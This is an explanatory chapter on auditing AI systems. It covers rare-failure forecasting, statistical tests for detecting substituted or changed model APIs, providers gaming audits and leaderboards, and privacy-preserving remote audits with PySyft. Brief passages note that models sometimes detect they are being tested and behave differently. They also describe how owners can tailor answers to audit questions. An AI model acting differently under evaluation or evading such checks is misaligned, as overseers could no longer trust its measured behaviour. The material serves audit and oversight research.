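The rule of three uses only whether each reply failed. Auditors can learn more if they also know how close each prompt came to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information from a small test to predict the worst result among far more queries.

They first estimate the probability $p_i$ that each test query produces the bad behaviour, then convert it into a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it:

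$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$$

Here $Q_\psi(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ would exceed, and $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. An auditor who has tested only 900 queries can set $n$ to 90,000 to forecast the score of the most dangerous query among 90,000. In trials involving dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86% of forecasts over this range were within a factor of ten of the true value.

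This extrapolates a long way from very little data, though a factor of ten is a wide margin. A forecast of 1% could mean that the worst query succeeds anywhere from once in a thousand attempts to once in ten. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, but real attackers change tactics when something fails. Most of the experiments used token probabilities. Without them, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each query, so a test of 100 queries would require at least 10,000 replies.

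Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by altering the model's activations to make harmful replies more common. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to produce a reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would usually find no failures in 500 attempts. But the method needs the model's weights, so an outside auditor could use it on a closed model only with the owner's help.

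### Choosing more informative queries

Auditors with only black-box access can use fewer queries by choosing new ones based on earlier answers. Hartmann and colleagues built a tool called BAFA for measuring whether a model scores text less accurately for one group than for another. It trains two small models that match the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. BAFA then queries the audited model on the texts where the two disagree most, since those answers should narrow the range of possible gaps fastest.

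The first test of BAFA used a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately made biased. BAFA needed 144 queries on average to bring the error in the estimated gap below 0.02, on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1. A random sample balanced across groups needed 5,956, or 41 times as many. The reduction was smaller with a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, which had to identify people's occupations from their biographies. BAFA needed 340 queries and the balanced sample needed 1,748. With an allowed error of 0.05, BAFA needed 148 and the balanced sample 212.

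These figures record when the error fell below the target. The researchers could check this because they knew the right answer, but a real auditor couldn't. BAFA also starts with about 50,000 correctly labelled texts, and labelling them by hand could cost far more than the queries it saves. BAFA makes most sense for a repeated audit, in which the auditor can use the same labelled texts every month. Choosing queries that the model's owner cannot recognise as a test is a separate problem.

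Adaptive testing can measure a model's ability with fewer questions by updating an estimate of that ability after each answer, then picking the question that should improve the estimate most. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports using up to 90% fewer questions for the same precision. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), deciding during the test when to stop cut the number of questions by 32% and the cost by 39%, compared with an adaptive test of fixed length.

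To choose questions well, the software needs an estimate of how difficult each one is, usually based on the answers of many earlier models. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that a new test may have no such answers to draw on, and that safety tests may need to cover every topic instead of a few informative ones. Picking difficult questions also makes the raw failure rate misleading, so the auditor has to reweight the results before applying them to ordinary users. The auditor should also fix the stopping rule in advance, because someone who checks the results after every reply and stops as soon as a difference looks significant will raise a false alarm far more often than 5% of the time.

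## Whether the audited model is the one that users get

Even a carefully measured error rate describes only the system the auditor tested. Users may get something different, for four reasons.

The model may change after the audit. A company that builds on a rented model refers to it by name, and the provider, which runs the model, can change what the name refers to. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that the audit result then no longer describes the model in use, and that nothing in the result shows this. Some changes are accidental. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that worsened Claude's replies for weeks before anyone noticed. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

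The provider may also serve a cheaper or altered version of the model. Several companies often sell access to the same open model, and one of them can cut costs by quantising it (storing its weights less precisely) or by sending some requests to a smaller model. An auditor who tested the original weights has then tested a different model from the one customers pay for.

An owner or provider may treat the auditor's queries differently from everyone else's. If its software detects a well-known test question, it could answer with the advertised model and use a cheaper one for ordinary customers.

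A model may behave differently when it detects a test, even if its owner wants an honest result. In recent evaluations, models have sometimes written that they thought they were being tested. Checking that users get the audited model doesn't solve this, because the model is the same in the test and in ordinary use.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) detects altered and updated models by comparing two samples of replies. An auditor can check whether a provider has altered an open model by running the published weights and comparing the replies with the provider's. The auditor can also check whether an API has changed since the audit by comparing current replies with ones saved during the audit. Only this second comparison is possible for a closed model, and it can't show that the audited model was the one advertised.

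The auditor first collects samples from the reference and the API. In the main experiments, the prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each to be continued for up to 50 tokens. The reference and the API each produced 250 replies, an average of ten per fragment, with the same settings.

The next step is to measure how different the two samples are. Even a single model gives varied replies, so the auditor has to find out whether replies from the two sources differ more from each other than replies from one source do. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt, $k$, is the share of positions at which they have the same token. Replies to different prompts count as having no similarity. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then combines three averages:

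$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim P}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P,\,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')]$$

$P$ stands for the reference and $Q$ for the API, and each $z$ is a prompt with its reply. Suppose two reference replies to the same prompt match at 20% of positions on average, two API replies at 22%, and a reference reply and an API reply at 19.5%. The discrepancy for that prompt is $0.20+0.22-2\times0.195=0.03$, and the auditor averages this over the prompts. If both sources were the same model, the three averages would differ only by chance, and the discrepancy would be close to zero.

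The auditor uses a permutation test to find out whether chance could explain a discrepancy of 0.03. The auditor mixes all 500 replies together, divides them at random into two groups of 250, and recalculates the discrepancy. The p-value is the share of 1,000 such shuffles that produce a discrepancy at least as large as the original. If four do, the p-value is 0.004, and the auditor can reasonably conclude that the two sources differ. An auditor who has the reference weights can instead draw many pairs of samples from the reference and measure the discrepancy between the samples in each pair. Gao and colleagues did this in their simulations and found that shuffling gave similar results.

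The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% in simulations with quantised and watermarked models (watermarks are hidden statistical patterns in the text). The test was much weaker at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text. An auditor can therefore sometimes detect a change without guessing which subject it concerns.

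In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one provider. The endpoints came from nine companies and covered four of Meta's Llama models. The researchers gave providers some leeway by failing an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

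Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection, and its code is public, so others can repeat the test.

Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. But the size of the discrepancy doesn't measure quality. On a set of programming tasks, endpoints that were further apart tended to differ more in accuracy, but the discrepancy explained only about 39% of the variation. A failed test is a good reason to ask the provider what it changed, though the change may be harmless.

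Passing the test is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on resellers that claim to offer well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from the official version's on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. The paper cautions that passing would not have proved the reseller's model genuine, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

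### Small and partial substitutions

A provider that wants to hide a substitution can choose one that is hard to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the main detection methods against quantised models and other forms of concealment.

Asking the model what it is didn't help much. Models usually named their family and maker, but gave correct details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. A hidden system prompt could also make them give another model's name. When Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish original models from quantised ones, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that were about 98% accurate at identifying which of several models wrote a text.

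Benchmark scores hardly differed either. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama-3 70B scored 78.17% and a quantised version 77.84%. Detecting that gap would take about 247,000 independent questions per version, by the sample-size formula for comparing two groups, but MMLU has only about 14,000. Asking both versions the same questions would reduce the number needed, but the auditor would still need a copy of the original.

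Model Equality Testing had less than 20% power to detect quantised versions of smaller models, much lower than the median power Gao and colleagues reported for a wider range of changes. Quantisation seems easier to detect in larger models. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple classifier distinguished the text of quantised and unquantised versions almost perfectly for Llama-3 70B but did no better than chance for the 8B model. But Cai and colleagues' classifiers had failed on a 70B model, so the result may also depend on the classifier and on how closely the prompts match.

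The test did better on larger models, but only if the provider substituted most of the replies. Once the substitute wrote just 20% of them, the test detected the change no more often than it would raise a false alarm. The formula explains this. If a share $q$ of replies come from a substitute $A$ and the rest from the advertised model $P$, then

$$\text{MMD}(P,\,(1-q)P+qA)=q^2\,\text{MMD}(P,A).$$

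If one customer in five gets the wrong model ($q=0.2$), the discrepancy is only 4% of what it would be under full substitution, so the auditor would need far more replies to detect it.

Honest providers can also fail tests that compare their replies with those of a reference copy of the model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services, with settings meant to make the output predictable, and no service matched the researchers' own copy of the same model on every prompt. Differences in hardware and software were probably responsible, so an auditor who accuses a provider of fraud because of a small discrepancy could easily be wrong.

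Token probabilities give stronger evidence, since quantisation changes them even when it doesn't change the words. But many providers don't return them, they also vary with hardware and software, and the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test would reliably catch a determined provider. They saw more promise in hardware attestation, in which the machine itself reports which software it is running.

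### A test made of ordinary prompts

Odd prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles, may stand out from normal traffic. Zhu, Ye and colleagues therefore designed a test that works on prompts like those real users send and needs only one API reply to each (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025).

The auditor sends every prompt once to the API and many times to a trusted local copy of the model. For each position in a reply, the local copy lists the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the reply scores higher the further down these lists its tokens appear. If the API's reply scores higher than 30 of 100 local replies, its rank is 0.30. If the API serves the same model, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. If too many are near 1, the API is choosing unlikely tokens more often than the genuine model does.

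A standard statistical test measures how far the ranks are from an even spread. With $n$ prompts and the ranks sorted from lowest to highest, the statistic is

$$W=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(u_j-\frac{j-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}.$$

Here $u_j$ is the $j$-th lowest rank. The sum increases as the ranks move away from the evenly spaced points $(j-0.5)/n$. The auditor rejects the claim that the models are the same if a value this large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance.

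Zhu and colleagues report that their test had more statistical power than Model Equality Testing for the same number of API calls, including when the provider replaced only some of the replies. But the test works only for open models, because the auditor needs a local copy of the model. Ordinary prompts also don't protect the audit if the provider can identify the auditor another way, such as by name.

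Other methods try to identify the substitute. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), a tool called LLMmap can distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight queries. Its developers designed it to ignore small changes, so it is suited to catching a reseller who swaps models, but not to detecting a minor update. Newer work such as *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute.

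### Checking for changes every hour

An auditor has to keep testing to know when a result has expired, so the cost of each test matters. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) keep it low by sending only the prompt "x", asking for one token in reply, and recording the log probabilities that the API reports for the most likely tokens.

These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the auditor repeats the request several times and averages them. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ is the average log probability of token $i$ in the first set of requests and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ its average in the second, the difference between the sets is

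$$S=\frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{tok}}}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of different tokens the API reported. As in Model Equality Testing, shuffling the requests between the two sets shows how large $S$ would be by chance. One letter is enough because most changes to a model affect nearly all its weights, and so the probabilities of its reply to almost any prompt.

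The researchers changed open models by different amounts to test which methods could detect the changes. The detection score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | What the API must return | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
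| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | The first token | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The last row comes from a later experiment on a different set of models, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others.

Log probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the endpoints available through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned the probabilities it needs. Access can also get worse during monitoring. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter stopped accepting requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output.

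### Border inputs

The later method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which the model rates two tokens as equally good first words, which the researchers call border inputs. If the model gives two tokens the scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, the odds of choosing the first over the second at temperature $T$ are

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{(z_1-z_2)/T}.$$

If two tokens have equal scores, they are equally likely at any temperature. Suppose an update raises the first token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to only about 50.25%, which would take a very large sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds in its favor become about 22,000 to 1, so the second token almost never appears.

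Most prompts don't have this property. If one token is clearly ahead, the model will almost always choose it at a low temperature, before and after a small update. The auditor finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produced more than one answer. Exact ties should be very rare in theory, but they are common enough to find because computers round the scores and don't always calculate them identically.

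The auditor records 50 answers to each border input and later requests three more. If two answers are equally likely, all three new ones will match by luck 25% of the time, so one prompt is weak evidence. If the three answers match for each of five prompts, the result is unlikely to be luck, which would produce it about once in 1,000 checks.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. The method failed completely on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the hidden text included the first token. It also requires control over the temperature, which most consumer products don't offer.

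### How often models change

Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open models, which users might have expected to stay the same. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

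This works out at 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes happened at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 42% chance ($e^{-0.86}$) of going a year without one. But the rate varied from zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 a year at Fireworks, so the average is a poor guide to any particular provider. Some changes may also have been trivial. In one case, only the displayed tokens changed, not their probabilities.

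The test with border inputs found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. That rate is higher, but it comes from a short period and a different sample. Together AI had announced one of the changes in its public changelog: it redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. A customer who didn't read the changelog could have used the new model under the old name without knowing it.

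Neither method can distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether the change is harmful. Both are useful mainly for deciding when to repeat an audit. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* argues that even a provider's ordinary operations can change what answers users under the same model name. If so, an auditor should record more than the name when publishing a result.

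The charity auditing the welfare chatbot can't use either of the cheap methods, because the county's website returns no token probabilities and has no temperature setting. However, it could save ten replies to each of 25 questions on the day of the audit and compare them with new replies every month. A large difference would be a reason to repeat the full test of 2,000 questions. Some differences would be false alarms, since even a new greeting at the start of every reply would change the result.

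### Owners who can adapt their answers

All these tests become less reliable if the owner knows which questions the auditor asks. After a fairness audit, for example, an owner could change the model but keep its answers to the audited questions the same, and repeating the audit would not detect the change. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked whether an auditor could choose questions that greatly limit such changes.

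Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all models the owner could use, $h$ the audited model and $S$ the questions the auditor asked. The owner can switch to any model that gives the same answers on $S$:

$$\mathcal{H}(h,S)=\{h'\in\mathcal{H}: h'(x)=h(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\}$$

An audit is manipulation-proof if the property it measures, $\mu$, is nearly the same for all of these models:

$$\max_{h',h''\in\mathcal{H}(h,S)}|\mu(h')-\mu(h'')|<\epsilon$$

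Yan and Zhang took $\mu$ to be demographic parity, which compares how often different groups receive a favourable decision, and developed algorithms for choosing the questions.

This can work well if $\mathcal{H}$ is small. Suppose the auditor knows that a benefits program approves everyone whose income is below some limit between $0 and $100,000. The auditor can ask about an income of $50,000, then $25,000 or $75,000, and keep halving the range. After ten questions, the auditor knows the limit to within about $100, and the owner can't move it outside that range without contradicting an earlier answer.

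Modern models are far more flexible. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) proves that no strategy for choosing questions beats random sampling if the owner's models can fit any set of answers, because one answer then places no limit on the others. Suppose a program makes decisions about 5,000 men and 5,000 women. The auditor checks 1,000 of each and finds that it approves 60% of both groups. An owner who preserves only those 2,000 answers could approve anywhere from 12% to 92% of all the men, and likewise of the women, so the real gap could be as large as 80 percentage points. Checking a different 1,000 men and 1,000 women would leave the owner just as much room to change the other answers.

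The result assumes that the model makes yes-or-no decisions, that it can represent any pattern of them, and that the owner keeps its earlier answers. Language models write text and vary their replies, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but they are flexible enough for the same concern to arise. A random sample still gives a fair estimate if the owner answers honestly, and a second sample of questions the owner hasn't seen could reveal a later change.

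An auditor can better detect altered answers if it knows something the model's owner doesn't. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Bourrée and colleagues study a platform that receives all the audit questions at once and may alter its answers before returning them. The auditor has a prior, which they define as the set of models it can reasonably expect for the task, and checks whether the answers could plausibly have come from one of them.

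The charity might have 200 case files in which a tribunal has already decided who qualified for a benefit. Suppose the chatbot approves exactly equal shares of men and women but contradicts the tribunal in 30% of cases, whereas similar systems do so in 5%. The equal shares would then look more like answers prepared for an audit than like fairness. The chatbot could also be inaccurate, so the charity would need to know how well a normal system performs on such cases.

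This defence fails if the provider knows the exact prior, as *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) explains. The charity's private case files would therefore be more useful than a public dataset. The same paper proposes hiding the auditor's questions from the provider with cryptography, so that the prior would no longer need to be secret.

### Choosing which version gets measured

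An owner can also distort a public result without altering any answers, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Companies and journalists often cite the site's ranking, which is based on these votes.

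Chatbot Arena let some companies test versions of their models privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. The version on the public leaderboard also didn't have to match the one the company sold through its API.

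Testing many versions raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Each score depends partly on which users happened to vote and on the opponents the model faced. If $\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N$ are the measured scores of $N$ equally good versions, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)]>\mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

for any single version $k$, provided that $N$ is at least 2 and the scores contain some random error.

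To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points above their average by luck. A company can gain more if its versions really differ. For example, two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

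The researchers also simulated the effect, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain. One passage gives about 100 points for testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20. The live experiment is more convincing, though it covered only two pairs of models. Nobody outside Meta and the site's organisers could say how much Meta gained, because the scores of its private versions weren't public. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard and so an interest in stricter rules for its competitors. They disclose this in the paper.

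Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, for example three. An audit commissioned by the owner has a similar weakness if the owner chooses which version the auditor sees. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) warns that most kinds of audit can fail to detect when an owner has selected a convenient model from many candidates. It suggests that owners register their selection process in advance so that an auditor with the code and data can check whether they followed it.

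## Running an auditor's code on data the auditor cannot see

An auditor can learn things from an owner's usage logs that test prompts can't reveal. The welfare office's log would show how many claimants asked about appeals and what the chatbot told each of them. But the office can't give the charity a copy, because claimants type in their names, debts and illnesses. With PySyft, the charity can instead send its code to run on the log and get back only the answer.

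PySyft began in 2017 as privacy software for machine learning. Researchers could use it to train a model on patient scans from several hospitals, for example, while each hospital kept its own scans. OpenMined says it began working on the evaluation of proprietary AI systems in 2020. An auditor who wants to study a company's logs has much the same problem as those researchers, since both need an answer from records they have no right to read.

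### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory behind this approach. An arrangement has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which shows that a bag is safe without revealing what else is inside.

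They describe three obstacles to sharing information this precisely. Anyone who receives a copy can use it for other purposes. Facts also come bundled together, so the office might have to disclose a claimant's whole conversation to prove that one deadline was wrong. A trusted inspector could read everything and report only the deadline, but then somebody would have to check the inspector's work.

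To overcome these obstacles, an arrangement may need up to five components, which Trask and colleagues compare to the protections on a letter.

| Component | For a letter | For an audit of the chatbot's log |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | The charity can analyse the log but can't read it |
| Output privacy | Leaving private details out of the letter | Nobody can work out a claimant's details from the answer |
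| Input verification | The signature | The charity can check that the log is genuine |
| Output verification | The wax seal | The charity can check that its own code produced the answer |
| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | The agreed parties control which code runs |

The framework doesn't determine which rules are good. If the welfare office allowed only flattering questions and enforced that rule perfectly, it would satisfy the definition. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and advise people to ask for whom an "ideal" flow of information is ideal.

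### One query, step by step

OpenMined's tutorial demonstrates the process on a log of 100 replies from GPT-2, an early language model. For the welfare chatbot, it would work like this:

1. The office installs a PySyft server and uploads the real log along with a mock copy. The mock has the same columns and format but contains made-up questions and replies.
2. The charity downloads the mock and uses it to write and test its code. The code might find every reply that gives an appeal deadline, compare it with the correct one and count the errors.
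3. The charity submits the code with a short explanation. PySyft ties the request to this log, so the office isn't approving the code for use on anything else.
4. Someone at the office reads the code, tries it on the mock and perhaps asks for changes.
5. If the office approves the request, the code runs on the real log.
6. The charity downloads the result, such as 1,140 wrong deadlines in 9,500 replies. It never sees the replies themselves.

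The office can refuse any request at step 4. In the tutorial, the owner also runs the code on the real data and sees the result before releasing it, so an owner could approve a question and then withhold the answer because it was embarrassing. Software could discourage this by publishing every request before the owner sees any results, which would make refusals visible, but it can't force the office to approve a request. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) notes that owners have been able to refuse any question in OpenMined's deployments so far, and calls for legislation to override refusals of important research.

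### On-site access, fixed APIs and open release

On-site access gives researchers similar freedom to choose their questions. The US government, for example, runs secure research centres for sensitive statistics. A vetted researcher enters without electronic devices, analyses the data on a secure computer and leaves without the results. An employee reviews the code, runs it and sends the results later. PySyft follows nearly the same procedure, but the researcher doesn't have to travel.

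However, an auditor who cannot see the data can miss problems they didn't think to look for. Someone scrolling through the log might notice that the chatbot keeps giving out a disconnected phone number, while a remote auditor would find this only if their code checked the phone numbers.

A fixed API suits an owner who expects many people to ask the same few questions. The welfare office could build one that returned the number of conversations per month, and nobody would have to review any code. But if the charity wanted to count wrong deadlines, the office would have to add a new function. OpenMined's case study for the UK government, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, points out that an owner could refuse such a request because of the cost.

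Open release gives the auditor the most freedom, but the owner can't take the data back. According to the same case study, a released copy of a model may also come to differ from the version in production. A data clean room gives researchers access for a fixed period and then deletes the data and their code, which reduces the risk of the owner losing control of the data. But OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* argues that clean rooms make studies hard to repeat.

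### Differential privacy and its budget

Even if the log stays hidden, the answers to an auditor's questions can reveal what is in it. Suppose the charity asks how many claimants mentioned HIV and gets the answer 812. It then asks the same question about everyone except one named woman and gets 811. Together, the two answers show that she mentioned HIV.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. Let $D$ be the log and $D'$ the same log without one person's data. A procedure $M$ that produces answers is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any such pair of logs and any set of possible answers $A$,

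$$P[M(D)\in A]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in A],$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. If $\varepsilon=1$, including the woman's data can make an answer at most 2.7 times as likely. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, it can change the probability by only about 1%, so the answer reveals almost nothing about her.

The usual method for a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If each person can change the count by at most 1, the standard deviation of the noise is

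$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, that is about 1.4. The charity's count of 1,140 wrong deadlines might come back as 1,139 or 1,142, which makes no practical difference.

Each further answer reveals a little more about the data, so the owner sets a total for $\varepsilon$, called the privacy budget. If 100 counts share a budget of 1 equally, each gets $\varepsilon=0.01$ and has noise with a standard deviation of about 141. A count of 1,140 would typically be wrong by around a tenth, and a count of 40 Somali speakers would be useless. Asking the same question 100 times and averaging the answers doesn't avoid this limit, because the average would have noise with a standard deviation of about 14, ten times as much as if the charity had used the whole budget on one answer.

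Dividing the budget equally among the questions is simplest but often not best. The charity could instead use half of it for the number of wrong deadlines and the rest for a few less important questions. Other methods of adding noise and tracking the budget allow more accurate answers to a long series of questions, but with a slightly weaker guarantee.

The noise must also be larger if one person can appear in several rows. If a claimant can have up to 50 conversations in the log, removing that person could change a count of conversations by 50. Even with the full budget, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 71. An owner could avoid the extra noise by protecting single conversations instead of people, but several answers together might then expose someone who used the chatbot often. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes an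 analytics service for marketers that protects whole users and enforces a strict budget.

The noise matters least in very large datasets and for common events. An error of 141 is negligible in a count of a million but can hide a harm that affects 40 people. An owner who sets a tiny privacy budget can therefore prevent an audit of small groups without formally refusing it. Differential privacy also protects individuals but not trade secrets, so an auditor could learn almost exactly what share of traffic a company sends to each algorithm.

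### The Christchurch Call pilots

In March 2019, a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and live-streamed the attack on Facebook. New Zealand and France responded by setting up the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies committed to eliminating terrorist and violent extremist content online. The companies also promised to examine whether their algorithms steer users towards it.

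Outside researchers had trouble getting the data to study social media recommendations. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a 2022 report, describes a year of discussions with several companies about such a study, often with governments as mediators. In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced a joint initiative to have OpenMined build the necessary tools. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined.

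The first phase ended in November 2023, after four researchers had used PySyft to query data at the video site Dailymotion and at LinkedIn. The four researchers named on the technical report were independent of the platforms but not of OpenMined, whose software the pilots were testing. A 2025 paper about the pilots lists all four under OpenMined's name.

### Dailymotion

*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers examined whether Dailymotion's algorithms gave extra promotion to "suggestive" videos. The company supplied about 10 million recommendation records, which included each video's view count, the algorithm that had recommended it and a suggestiveness score that combined signs of violence and sexual content.

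Beers and Toner report that the algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Wagh and colleagues add that the main algorithm, with 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while the other two recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. They suspect that Dailymotion separated the content deliberately, perhaps to protect advertisers or comply with regulations, but the records don't show the reason.

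Dailymotion calculated the suggestiveness scores itself. If its software had given a violent video a low score, the researchers would have counted the video as harmless. The pilot also didn't answer the question that had led to the Christchurch Call, because a video can recruit for a terrorist group without being violent or sexual.

In a separate analysis, the top 10% of videos received 75% of the main algorithm's recommendations. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every video gets an equal share and close to 1 if a single video gets nearly everything, was 0.68 for the main algorithm and 0.44 for one of the others.

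Accounts differ on how Dailymotion protected its users' privacy. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* describes all answers in the pilots as differentially private. Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion relied on its data governance team to approve each query by hand, though they also mention a differentially private calculation of the Gini coefficient.

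Manual approval takes staff time. If ten auditors each revise their code 20 times, the owner has 200 pieces of code to read. Software can do much of this work when auditors need only counts and averages, because it can add the noise, deduct each answer from the privacy budget and stop answering when the budget runs out. Free-form code is harder to check. A dishonest auditor could write a program that appears to calculate an average but hides a user's message in the digits of the result.

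Wagh and colleagues propose that owners could have a language model check requests against written privacy rules. Auditors might be able to trick the model, so owners would still need strict limits on what the code could return. Beers and Toner say OpenMined is developing a way for auditors to keep their code secret. If it succeeds, these limits will matter even more, because owners won't be able to review the code.

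### LinkedIn

LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows. Each row recorded the top post in a user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, a project that makes differential privacy software. LinkedIn required the researchers to use OpenDP's software, and its data managers set the privacy budgets.

The researchers compared the industries represented in the posts with US employment figures. Technology, finance and law appeared two to three times as often as their share of American jobs, and manual work appeared less often than its share. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that PySyft can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases", but the comparison can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of LinkedIn's membership. If lawyers use LinkedIn more than builders do, even a neutral algorithm would show more posts about law. To separate the two, the researchers would need to compare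 the posts the algorithm put first with all the posts it could have chosen, but the dataset contained only those it put first.

The Gini coefficient was 0.31 for LinkedIn's AI ranking and 0.28 for a traditional one (both ±0.02), so there may be no real difference. Both figures are far lower than the 0.68 for Dailymotion's main algorithm, but that isn't good evidence that LinkedIn's algorithm is fairer, because a popular video can be shown to anyone for years, whereas a LinkedIn post mainly interests the author's contacts for a few days.

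The mock data also caused problems. Wagh and colleagues say the researchers could not have written working queries without it, but it was smaller and tidier than the real data. Its values followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real data had many extreme values. Code that had worked on the mock data ran into difficulties on the real log, and the researchers had to learn what the real data looked like one request at a time.

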